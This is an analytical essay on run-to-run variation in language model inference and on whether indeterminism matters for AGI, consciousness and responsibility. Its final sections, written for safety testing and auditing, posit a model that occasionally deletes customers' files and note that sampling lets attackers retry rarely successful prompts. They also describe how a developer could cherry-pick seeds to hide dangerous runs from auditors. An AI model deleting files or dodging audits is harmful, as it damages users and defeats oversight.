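A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time and runs them through the network as a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum a + b + c + d to explain how the size of the batch can change a result. If the batch contains only one request, the GPU has spare capacity, so one processing unit computes a + b, another computes c + d, and the GPU adds the two results. If the batch contains four requests, both units are already busy, so a single unit adds all four numbers from left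 to right. If the numbers are 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, and the GPU rounds each result to three significant digits, the same request gets 1,010 when it runs alone and 1,000 when it shares the batch.

This usually doesn't change the text, because the top token is well ahead of the others. It matters when two tokens nearly tie. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding picked a different word in each. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) traced one such reversal to a score that fell from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 allows at that size.

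*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found that changing the batch changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five fairly small models. If the steps were independent, even a 0.5% rate would give a 200-token answer a 63% chance of at least one change.

Once one token changes, the model is continuing a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of an answer often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched throughout. But once two versions differed, they usually differed again almost immediately.

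### Eighty answers to one prompt

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a widely cited demonstration in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. Its researchers sent Alibaba's large model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

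All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with Feynman's date of birth and the word "in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The researchers then replaced the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

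This made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. A better kernel for attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, reduced that to 42 seconds.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the server was arguably deterministic even before the change, because the full set of requests it was handling determined every answer. But each customer knows only her own request, which doesn't determine her answer by itself. Whether the server is deterministic therefore depends on which inputs we count, as it does with the sampler's seed.

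Hardware is another of these inputs. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding on 30 competition problems under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, its score had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or nearly three problems. In FP32, the score was the same every time. A model that didn't write out long reasoning varied by only about 2 points in BF16, probably because shorter answers have fewer near-ties.

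### Repeatable servers since 2025

Two widely used programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, soon adopted batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. These kernels can be slow. When Gond and colleagues had SGLang handle eleven requests at once, it ran at 931 tokens per second. When just one of the eleven needed a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

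Their alternative is to generate text on the fast kernels, check it periodically with a calculation that always adds in the same order, and go back to the last matching token if the two disagree. Chu and colleagues save more time by checking only the steps where the top tokens are nearly tied. For Llama-3.1-8B, this meant checking about 19% of steps, and the method still made every answer in their tests repeatable.

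Zhao and colleagues leave most of the fast kernels unchanged and keep the batch size constant. Their system processes each prompt separately, then generates answers in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels, but it wastes most of its work when only a few people are using the server.

Some software that promises repeatable answers doesn't deliver them. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and sampler state always give the same scores, down to the last bit. They tested vLLM's and SGLang's repeatable modes by changing the batch, splitting a prompt into pieces, and reusing stored results from earlier requests. Most combinations passed with Llama-3.1-8B, but with Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, every combination failed some cases of each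 test. A difference in the last bit usually leaves the text unchanged, but not always, as the near-ties show. Qin and colleagues also built their own server, with a computer-checked proof that these changes to batching, splitting and reuse can't affect the scores, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

### Karelin's suggestion

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues suggest in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that this variation, which most engineers treat as a nuisance, may help explain why the models are so capable. They work on artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in machines.

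1. In a deterministic system, the starting conditions and the rules fix everything that happens, so meaning can't make any difference to what the system does.
2. A program that someone can rerun exactly has nothing at stake, because nothing is lost if it stops. Living things aren't like this.
3. Large language models vary from run to run even when their operators try to prevent it. Each run is therefore unrepeatable, or "mortal".
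4. This variation has appeared along with the recent gains in ability. It may be a condition for some of those abilities, and it may bring the models closer to real understanding.

Karelin and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and there is little evidence for the fourth step. Larger models are more capable and also run on more processors at once, so variation and ability would increase together even if neither affected the other. They also cite work in which adding noise while training robot controllers made them more robust. That is a good reason to add noise during training, but it doesn't show that a trained model needs noise when it answers.

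The sources give three causes for the variation. The first, on which they all agree, is rounding. The second is that thousands of operations run in parallel and finish in an arbitrary order, so the numbers are added in an arbitrary order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this second explanation. Its researchers point out that multiplying the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, and that a language model normally uses no operation whose result depends on which processor finishes first. They give the third cause, which is that the order of addition depends on the size of the batch.

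If the variation is caused by the size of the batch, an operator could record that size and repeat the run. The variation would then come from the conditions under which the model is run, and would not be "intrinsic" to the model, the word Karelin and colleagues use for the indeterminism.

But the lab's account is incomplete. Qi and colleagues sent prompts to an Nvidia H100 GPU in batches of one, with greedy decoding, and still got two or three different texts in four runs. The variation came from the software's default attention routine, and all the runs were identical when they switched it off. They didn't establish why the routine varied, but one possibility is that processors finished in an arbitrary order. So Karelin and colleagues may be partly right about the cause, but operators could still remove it by changing a setting.

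Their third cause is chaos, in which a deep network magnifies tiny differences. Chu and colleagues tracked the values that a network stores for each token and found that differences did not build up from one token to the next. The effect of the batch stayed small and steady until the model produced a different token, then jumped by a factor of 12 or more. Small differences may still grow within the calculation for a single token. But the large differences between finished answers arise mostly because the model continues from text that has already changed. The same would happen in any system that builds on its earlier choices.

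### Their test

Karelin and colleagues propose that randomness plays no constructive role in a system if removing it doesn't change the system's behaviour.

The result depends on what counts as behaviour. If every exact wording counts, then batch-invariant kernels changed the Qwen model's behaviour, because they reduced its 80 different biographies of Feynman to one. But by that standard, a loose wire that occasionally swapped "Queens, New York" for "New York City" would also play a constructive role. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) makes much the same distinction as Hydari and Iqbal, between variation in a model's output and variation in what the larger process does with that output.

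Karelin and colleagues are trying to explain the models' abilities, so the relevant measure is how well the models perform. By the averaging argument, some fixed order of addition must do at least as well on average as an order that varies. An engineer could still pick a worse order. But all the orders approximate the same calculation, and there is no obvious reason why always using one would make a model worse at mathematics.

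Rounding also introduces far less randomness than a sampler, because it changes the token only when two candidates nearly tie. If randomness during answering adds to a model's abilities, we should see this much more clearly by comparing greedy decoding with sampling.

### Greedy and sampled scores

Three recent papers report such comparisons on different tasks. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) compared one greedy answer with eight sampled answers to each of the 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. It tested pairs of models in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The scores below are from tests without the improvement the paper proposes. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) included a general multiple-choice exam. *Scrouting* (2026) gave a model 450 programming tasks and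 measured how well it found the files a programmer would need to change.

| Model and task | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, competition mathematics | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B), multiple choice | 73.2% | 68.8% to 71.8% |
| Code search, finding the right files | 11.0% | 30.6% |

Sampling scored lower than greedy decoding in two rows and higher in two. The competition had only 30 problems, so Qwen's higher score with greedy decoding amounts to little more than one extra problem solved and could easily be luck.

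Greedy decoding does better than sampling on multiple choice if a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Similarly, if 70% of the cards in a deck are blue, betting on blue every time wins more often than betting on blue 70% of the time.

The DeepSeek-R1 model is different because it writes long passages of reasoning. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) found a similar contrast. Greedy and sampled averages differed by at most 1.7 points with Qwen2.5-Math, but by 12 to 18 points with a DeepSeek-R1 model, because greedy decoding made the model repeat itself without finishing.

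Once a text has repeated a phrase a few times, repeating it again becomes the most likely continuation. Suppose each token of the loop has a 95% probability. Greedy decoding stays in the loop while this holds, but a random sampler has less than a 1% chance of following it for 100 tokens. Rounding rarely breaks the loop, because it changes the greedy choice only when the top two tokens are nearly tied, and 95% and 5% are far apart.

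The developers of two recent reasoning models, Qwen-3.5 and Nemotron-H, recommend sampling at a temperature of 0.6, according to *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026).

The code-search result has a different explanation, which is that sampling made the model answer more often, though slightly less accurately. With greedy decoding, the model named any files in only 21% of tasks, and in those tasks it found 52% of the right ones. With sampling, it named files in 72% of tasks, and in those it found 43% of the right ones. A deterministic rule that made the model answer more often might have achieved much the same, though *Scrouting* gives no result for one.

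So greedy decoding can seriously damage a reasoning model's performance, but this doesn't show that the model needs indeterminism. By the averaging argument, some deterministic way of picking tokens scores at least as well as sampling does on average, though it need not be greedy decoding.

### Repeated attempts

Variety is useful in a different way when a model can try more than once. Suppose a model solves a programming problem one time in five, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 89% of the time, while ten identical attempts will succeed no more often than a single attempt.

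Even at temperature 0, a model's answers can vary between runs, so repeated runs give it several chances at a question. In the study by Atil and colleagues, GPT-4o typically scored 69% on college mathematics. Over ten runs, it got 88% of the questions right at least once and 44% right every time. Mixtral-8x7B had the widest gap, with 75% and 3%. The at-least-once figures are weak evidence of ability, because random guessing among four options would get 94% of questions right at least once in ten tries. Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to pick out the right answer.

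### Majority votes

If nothing can check the answers, we can sample several and take the most common. In the competition results above, voting among eight samples raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 32.5% to 40%, compared with 23.3% for greedy decoding. For Qwen-2.5, voting and greedy decoding both scored 16.7%.

A vote can beat greedy decoding because the most likely first step doesn't always lead to the most likely answer. Suppose a model starts a problem with algebra 40% of the time and then always gets 7. It draws a diagram 30% of the time and tries small cases the other 30%, and both methods always lead to 9. Greedy decoding starts with algebra and answers 7. But the model's most likely answer is 9, at 60%, and a vote among enough samples will almost certainly pick it.

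Taking a vote over sampled answers helps only if the right answer is also the model's most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, adding votes makes the result worse. The vote uses random draws, but its result becomes less random as the number of samples grows. It estimates which answer is most probable, and that depends only on the prompt, the network and the sampler's settings.

### Exploration in training

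Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program rewards the correct attempts, and training makes the steps in those attempts more probable. If every attempt were the same, the model would never find a better method. This is probably the strongest case for randomness in language models, and it resembles Turing's reason for putting a random element in a learning machine.

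Variation from rounding has no such benefit here and can do harm. One program usually generates the attempts, and another calculates how to adjust the network. Because the two add numbers in different orders, they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. The second program therefore bases its adjustments on attempts that came from a slightly different model.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of this disagreement by training an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. In an ordinary run, the model's rewards collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the researchers made both programs calculate exactly the same probabilities, and also when they left the disagreement in place but added a standard correction for it.

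This experiment comes close to the test Karelin and colleagues proposed. The researchers removed the variation due to rounding but kept the sampling, and training worked better than in the uncorrected run. It is only one experiment with a fairly small model, but other developers have acted on the same reasoning. Qin and colleagues report that DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into the software that trains its V4 model.

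### Whether fixed seeds would do as well

The sampled scores above almost certainly came from pseudorandom generators, since standard software uses them. A pseudorandom generator with a known seed is deterministic, so any benefit from repeated attempts, votes or exploration in those results was available from a deterministic procedure.

On an ordinary server, saving the seed isn't enough to repeat a sampled answer. Suppose the rain-and-snow sampler draws u = 0.70005 and outputs "snow" because u is above the boundary of 0.7. If a larger batch moves the boundary to 0.7001, the same seed gives "rain". The server also has to keep track of which random numbers belong to which request, or two customers' requests that swap places in the batch could get each other's numbers.

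Zhao and colleagues dealt with both problems by fixing the order of addition and attaching the generator's state to each request. They tested three large models on 32 prompts at temperature 0.6, running each prompt alone and then in a batch of 32 with the same seed. Every token and its probability matched. The answers were at most eight tokens long, which is short for a test of this kind, but the researchers also give a proof that covers answers of any length, provided the kernels behave as described.

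With a system like this, someone who wants eight different attempts at a problem can use seeds 1 to 8 and repeat any attempt exactly. Using the same seed every time is a bad idea because it would produce eight copies of one attempt. A single seed may also be lucky, so it is a poor basis for judging a model. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a sampled test several times and reporting the average with its margin of error.

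This also answers much of the complaint in *Stochastic CHAOS*, which argues that "deterministic inference kills" a model's ability to express uncertainty and to explore several lines of reasoning. The paper objects to reducing a model to a single standard answer for each prompt. Greedy decoding does that, but sampling with a different known seed for each attempt still allows different answers, even though each answer is deterministic given its seed. The paper also recommends results that are reproducible as distributions, which a list of seeds can provide.

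Karelin and colleagues could reply that a pseudorandom generator supplies the wrong kind of randomness, because a model that anyone can rerun from a seed is what they call an immortal machine, however varied its answers. But if that model solves the same problems and explores as well in training as one that nobody can rerun, then by their own test the unrepeatable randomness plays no constructive role.

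## 2022 to 2026: why most AGI discussions set determinism aside, and who objects

Karelin and colleagues are unusual in connecting a model's abilities with indeterminism. Most people who write about AGI never mention the subject, and those who do tend to dismiss it quickly, for three reasons. They define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. They think human brains may be deterministic too, and that if brains aren't, the difference may be just noise. And they doubt that anyone could tell from the outside whether a system is deterministic.

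*intelligence and determinism* (1998), a short web page, replies to an argument about AI that used the word "deterministic" by asking what determinism has to do with intelligence. Programs that run on several processors at once often give different results from run to run, yet nobody thinks Photoshop becomes intelligent on a computer with two processors. The extra speed might make an intelligent program easier to write, but according to the page, the nondeterminism would cause only "debugging headaches".

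Like the lottery machine, Photoshop shows only that nondeterminism isn't enough for intelligence. Whether intelligence can do without it depends on the three reasons.

### Definitions that measure performance

In *Position*, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reviewed nine well-known accounts of AGI and drew six principles from them. One is to judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes, so an AGI needn't think as people do or be conscious. They grade systems on their performance compared with people and the range of tasks they cover. A "Competent AGI" does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks.

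They never mention determinism. They list Stockfish, a chess program, as one example of a superhuman but narrow system. With one processor thread, a fixed search depth and a cleared memory, Stockfish picks the same move in a given position every time. With several threads it may not, but its grade is the same in both cases.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and speed, and gives each one 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Neither the definition nor the list of abilities mentions determinism, so a deterministic program that passed every test would score 100%.

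More recent work takes the same approach. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, judging what a system accomplishes, not how. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) measures progress by Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, on which a deterministic agent can get the highest score.

The disagreements are about issues other than determinism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues for calling every system either narrow or general, and argue for five levels of generality instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Morris and colleagues give no fixed procedure for revising their levels or choosing benchmarks.

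Determinism is irrelevant under these definitions, but *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) rejects them. It argues that measures of performance leave out the internal qualities that make a system intelligent, and so give engineers no guidance on what to build. Block's lookup table is a good reason to take this objection seriously. Morris and colleagues also concede in a footnote that measures of process may become relevant as researchers better understand the insides of neural networks.

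But a definition based on process needn't exclude deterministic programs. Morris and colleagues reviewed two accounts that are about process. Mark Gubrud, who used the term AGI in 1997, meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Neither account requires the process to be undetermined, so a critic would need a separate argument for that requirement.

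### The comparison with brains

When a teacher says that AI is only a fixed set of equations, a common reply is that the human brain is probably deterministic too.

1. Either the laws of physics, together with a brain's state and inputs, determine what it will do, or they don't.
2. Suppose they do. People are generally intelligent, so determinism doesn't rule out general intelligence.
3. Suppose they don't. Then some of what happens in a brain is a matter of chance. An engineer can give a program chance events too, for instance by connecting it to a device that counts radioactive decays.
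4. In neither case does determinism give brains an advantage that programs can't have.

Step 2 is hard to reject. Someone who thinks determinism rules out intelligence has to accept that physicists could show Einstein wasn't intelligent by discovering that the universe is deterministic. Steward accepts the equivalent consequence for agency, but it is much less plausible for intelligence, which we normally judge by what a person can do.

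Step 3 is weaker because it assumes that whatever isn't determined is random. Counting radioactive decays wouldn't supply the non-computable process that Penrose proposes. But that process could be deterministic, as in his toy universe, so his proposal gives no reason to think that determinism itself is the obstacle.

Brains are noisy. When a signal reaches a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, the synapse often releases none of the chemical that would pass the signal on. This noise may be truly undetermined, or it may result from details too small to measure. The difference probably doesn't matter for intelligence, even if brains make good use of their noise. If secure pseudorandom generators exist, an efficient program that imitated a brain would do as well in any efficient exam with pseudorandom noise as with truly random noise.

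### What an observer can find out

*intelligence and determinism* also describes a black box that acts exactly as if it had a human inside, and may contain one. To find out whether the box is deterministic, we would have to put it in the same state twice and give it the same input. But the box has memory, so asking a question changes its state, and a different answer the second time doesn't show whether the box is deterministic. The page concludes that we would have to take the box apart.

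Turing argued that any finite record of behaviour fits some deterministic program. The problem with the black box is more practical, because its memory prevents us from repeating the experiment.

Most AI systems don't have this problem. An engineer can copy a program along with its memory and give both copies the same input. Even the student with the chatbot can come close to this by turning off any feature that carries information between conversations. The network then won't remember her earlier question when she starts a new conversation. GPT-5's lack of long-term memory, for which it scored zero, is a weakness, but it makes the model much easier to reset than a person.

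If her two answers differ, the student knows that her prompt doesn't determine the answer. If a thousand answers agree, she has good evidence that it does, or nearly does. She can't tell from the answers alone whether a difference came from the sampler, other customers' requests or a change the provider made overnight.

An observer can sometimes test an AI system for determinism, but an examiner doesn't need to. If she asks a thousand different questions once each, she can mark the answers in the same way whether or not the system would give the same answer to the same question again.

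### How current tests treat variation

Anyone who runs the tests has to deal with variation, even if the definitions may ignore it. Burnell and colleagues list stochasticity as one of three main sources of uncertainty in a system's score, along with the quality of the tasks and whether a test measures the faculty it is meant to measure. They warn that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex one with many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time and a fifty-step task about 8% of the time.

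Burnell and colleagues treat this variation as measurement noise, which makes a score less certain but doesn't count for or against the system's intelligence. Morris and colleagues say that a model that can write code but isn't reliably correct doesn't yet perform well enough. But a model that makes the same mistakes every time is also unreliable.

The best-known measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, is the "50% time horizon": the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. The measure also applies to deterministic models. Suppose a test has twenty one-hour tasks. A steady model solves the same ten on every run, while a variable model has an even chance of solving each one. Both succeed half the time, so both have a horizon of about an hour. A user would notice the difference, because retrying a failed task often works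 with the variable model and never with the steady one.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because providers often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

### Consciousness and deterministic training

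A calculator features in one of the few published arguments that do count determinism against AI. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, were responding to Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had suggested that the company's language model LaMDA might be sentient. They concluded that no language model built in this way can be conscious. Two of their arguments are about determinism:

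- LaMDA passes some questions to a set of tools that work deterministically, including a calculator, so part of its output is deterministic. People use calculators too, but a sentient agent may choose nondeterministically whether to use one and how far to trust the result.
- Training is deterministic, because anyone with the same data, method and pseudorandom numbers could recreate the model. We know of no consciousness that arose from a controllable, deterministic process, and conscious brains contain noise from many biological sources.

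The argument about the calculator isn't convincing. By Shardlow and Przybyła's own account, LaMDA generates the queries that go to its tools. If a sampler draws the tokens of those queries at random, whether the system uses the calculator is as random as anything else it does. And a person who always used a calculator for long division wouldn't be any less conscious.

The argument about training is based on a real pattern, but a pattern in the known cases doesn't show which of their shared features matter. Every being we know to be conscious is also an animal made of cells, and the same reasoning would make being an animal made of cells a requirement too.

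Suppose two laboratories train the same network on the same data, with the order of every addition fixed. One takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, and the other from a radioactive source that happens to produce exactly the same numbers. The finished networks have identical weights and give identical probabilities for every text. If deterministic training rules out consciousness, only the network trained with the radioactive source could be conscious. This seems very odd, though someone who thinks a mind depends on its history could accept it.

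Shardlow and Przybyła also cite Penrose as someone who makes nondeterminism crucial to consciousness, but his argument is about computability.

Their main argument relies on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, and doesn't involve determinism. Roughly, this controversial theory holds that a system is conscious only if its parts affect one another so closely that nobody can describe it as a collection of separate parts. Each time a language model's network computes probabilities for the next token, information flows through its layers in one direction. The input completely determines the first layer, so that layer can't belong to a conscious whole. Once that layer is excluded, the same reasoning excludes the next, and so on until no layers are left. Only a single token carries over from each pass to the next, which is also too little to unite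 the passes into one conscious system.

The argument about layers would apply to a one-way network with random noise, but not to a deterministic network with feedback loops. Shardlow and Przybyła would still deny that ordinary computers running such a network are conscious, because of the hardware's design. If they are right, language models aren't conscious, but a system could still be an AGI by any of the performance definitions.

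### New uses for a pencil

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman raised an objection about intelligence in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They argued that general intelligence requires the ability to find and use new affordances, which are the opportunities or obstacles that things present to an agent with a goal. For example, people make pencils for writing, but a pencil can also hold up someone's hair, prop open a window or punch a hole in a foil lid.

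1. What we can use an object for depends on our goals and on what else is around, so an object has no definite number of uses.
2. No rule leads from one use to the next. Knowing that a pencil writes doesn't tell us that it can hold up hair.
3. So nobody can write a complete list of an object's uses in advance.
4. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone has defined in advance.
5. So no algorithm can find new uses in the way that living things do, and AGI isn't achievable with algorithms.

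Hendrycks and colleagues include a similar task in their tests, listing as many uses for a pencil as possible. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each scored four out of six points on the group of fluency tests that includes this task. This is only weak evidence against Roli and colleagues, because people have written about many uses for pencils and a model may repeat them. Listing uses is also easier than noticing that the pencil on the desk would hold open a window that keeps falling shut.

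Step 4 is the doubtful one, because a program can find a use for an object without having a list of uses, just as a chess engine can find a good move without having a list of good moves. For example, a robot that can simulate how solid objects push against one another could look for a way to keep a window open by trying each object in the room in various positions. It could find that a pencil standing upright under the frame works, even though nobody programmed it with the idea of a window prop.

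Roli and colleagues could reply that the programmer still supplied the ideas of an object, a position and a force, whereas a living thing can find uses that its existing ideas don't cover. A learning program can also form new categories, although its designer chose its data and learning method. But people also start with senses and nervous systems they didn't choose, so it is hard to see why a fixed starting point would prevent a program, but not a person, from finding anything new.

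Hughes, Dennis and colleagues were more optimistic in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They said that nobody had yet built an AI system that keeps producing new things and improving itself, but that the ingredients were in place. They defined a system as open-ended for a given observer if its output keeps surprising the observer, but studying more of the earlier output makes later output easier to predict. A machine that only tosses coins isn't open-ended by this definition, because studying old tosses doesn't help predict new ones.

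This standard is easier to meet than Roli and colleagues' standard, since a program might surprise every human observer while exploring possibilities that its designer had defined. The mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are limited as evidence in the same way. If the proofs are correct, a program has gone well beyond what its designers knew. But mathematical proofs follow fixed rules of inference, so Roli and colleagues could say that they would expect algorithms to do well in mathematics.

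Their objection applies to all algorithms, deterministic or not. If every algorithm is limited to possibilities that someone defined in advance, then an algorithm that picks among them at random is too.

### Sampling and responsibility

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) considers whether a language model could be morally responsible for what it does. The argument has five steps.

1. Only an agent that makes commitments can be morally responsible. We blame someone who deliberately deceives another person, but not someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure.
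2. To make a commitment, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent like this has free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have no thoughts of this kind and don't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So they aren't morally responsible. The people and institutions that design, deploy and use them are.

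Keshet explains step 2 with a thermometer that shows 22°C. The reading means something to the people who look at it but nothing to the thermometer. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken.

Keshet argues that randomness adds indeterminacy but doesn't make a model the author of its answers, though a model that answers the same prompt differently may look as if it is choosing. In the rain-and-snow example, the sampler output "snow" because u happened to be 0.75, and the draw didn't involve weighing reasons for saying "snow". Keshet also holds that free will requires acting for reasons and owning what one does, not indeterminism. On his view, neither the varied answers that the student might cite nor the fixed equations that the teacher might cite are evidence about whether her chatbot is free. His argument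 would be the same if the model used greedy decoding.

Keshet seems right about sampling, but step 4 is much easier to dispute. He supports it partly by pointing out that language models learn to predict the next token from patterns in text, and he says that sampling plays no part in their training. But developers also train many reasoning models by sampling attempts from them and rewarding the successful ones. In any case, describing a mechanism doesn't show that reasons play no role in it. A scientist could describe a judge's decision entirely in terms of nerve cells, and the judge would still have had reasons for it.

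Keshet answers several objections of this kind, including one from Dennett's intentional stance. He replies that even if it is useful to assume a system has beliefs, this doesn't show that they mean anything to the system. Functionalists, who think a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, could say that the right organisation is enough for meaning. He answers that matching a person's behaviour doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because many functionalists also care about what happens inside the system, as Block's critics of the lookup table do.

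Keshet also considers compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can both exist, and who often call an action free if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. We could test a model by asking it to recommend a medicine, then adding that the patient is allergic to it. If the model's recommendations change sensibly in many cases like this, it responds to reasons in an ordinary sense. Keshet would say that this isn't enough, because the model doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. So the disagreement is about whether anything means something to the model, and the random draw has no bearing on that.

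His best evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. How often this happens surely varies between models, and a model given both statements can at least compare them. Fixing the seed wouldn't prevent the inconsistency, since the two conversations have different prompts.

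None of this limits how intelligent a language model could be, because a system could outperform every adult in Burnell and colleagues' sample without being responsible for anything.

### Rare behaviour

Variation matters most to people who test whether a system is safe. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting a customer's files each time it runs, and a tester runs it 1,000 times. The probability that she never sees this happen is

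(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

So she will miss the problem about 90% of the time. If customers then use the model a million times, we should expect it to delete somebody's files about 100 times.

After 1,000 runs without an incident, the tester can be 95% confident only that the probability is below about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 incidents in a million uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing a 1 in 10,000 behaviour at least once, she needs about 30,000 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent and that customers will use the model as she did, which is often optimistic.

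Making the model deterministic wouldn't remove the problem. The tester would need only one run to learn what the model does with a particular prompt, but it might delete files in response to one prompt in 10,000. If she tries 1,000 prompts at random, she will again miss this about 90% of the time.

Once someone has found a bad prompt, determinism helps engineers reproduce the failure and check whether they have fixed it. It also helps attackers, since a prompt that works once will work every time. When the model samples its answers, an attacker can keep sending a prompt that rarely works. A prompt that succeeds one time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts.

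A tester who can see the network's probabilities sometimes has a better method than counting. Suppose the command that deletes the files is four tokens long, and after a certain prompt the network gives each token a probability of 0.1, given the tokens before it. The tester can calculate that the sampler will produce the whole command with probability 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, without waiting for it to happen. But she has to know which text to look for. If the model could cause the same harm through thousands of different commands, or only after pages of reasoning, she may have to go back to counting.

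### Reproducible audits

Burnell and colleagues want an independent auditor to check a test's tasks and results. Suppose a developer reports no dangerous behaviour in 1,000 runs, and an auditor who repeats the test with new random numbers finds two cases. The developer may still have been honest. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 runs will produce no cases 37% of the time and exactly two cases 18% of the time.

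The auditor can check the original report much more precisely if the developer has kept the seeds, the settings and the full text the network received, and has a server that always adds numbers in the same order. She can then repeat each of the 1,000 runs and see whether it gives the same output.

This would confirm that the developer reported the runs accurately, but the developer may have chosen the seeds. Suppose the model does something dangerous in one run in 500. A list of 1,000 random seeds will produce no dangerous runs 13.5% of the time, so a developer who keeps trying new lists will find such a list after about seven attempts on average. The auditor will be able to reproduce every run on that list.

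The auditor can prevent this by choosing the seeds herself after the developer has handed over the model. She should also keep her test prompts private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend for test questions in general, so that nobody can train the model on them. Like Anna in matching pennies, she must make choices the developer can't predict. After that, it helps her if the model is deterministic given the prompt and seed, because anyone who doubts her findings can reproduce them.
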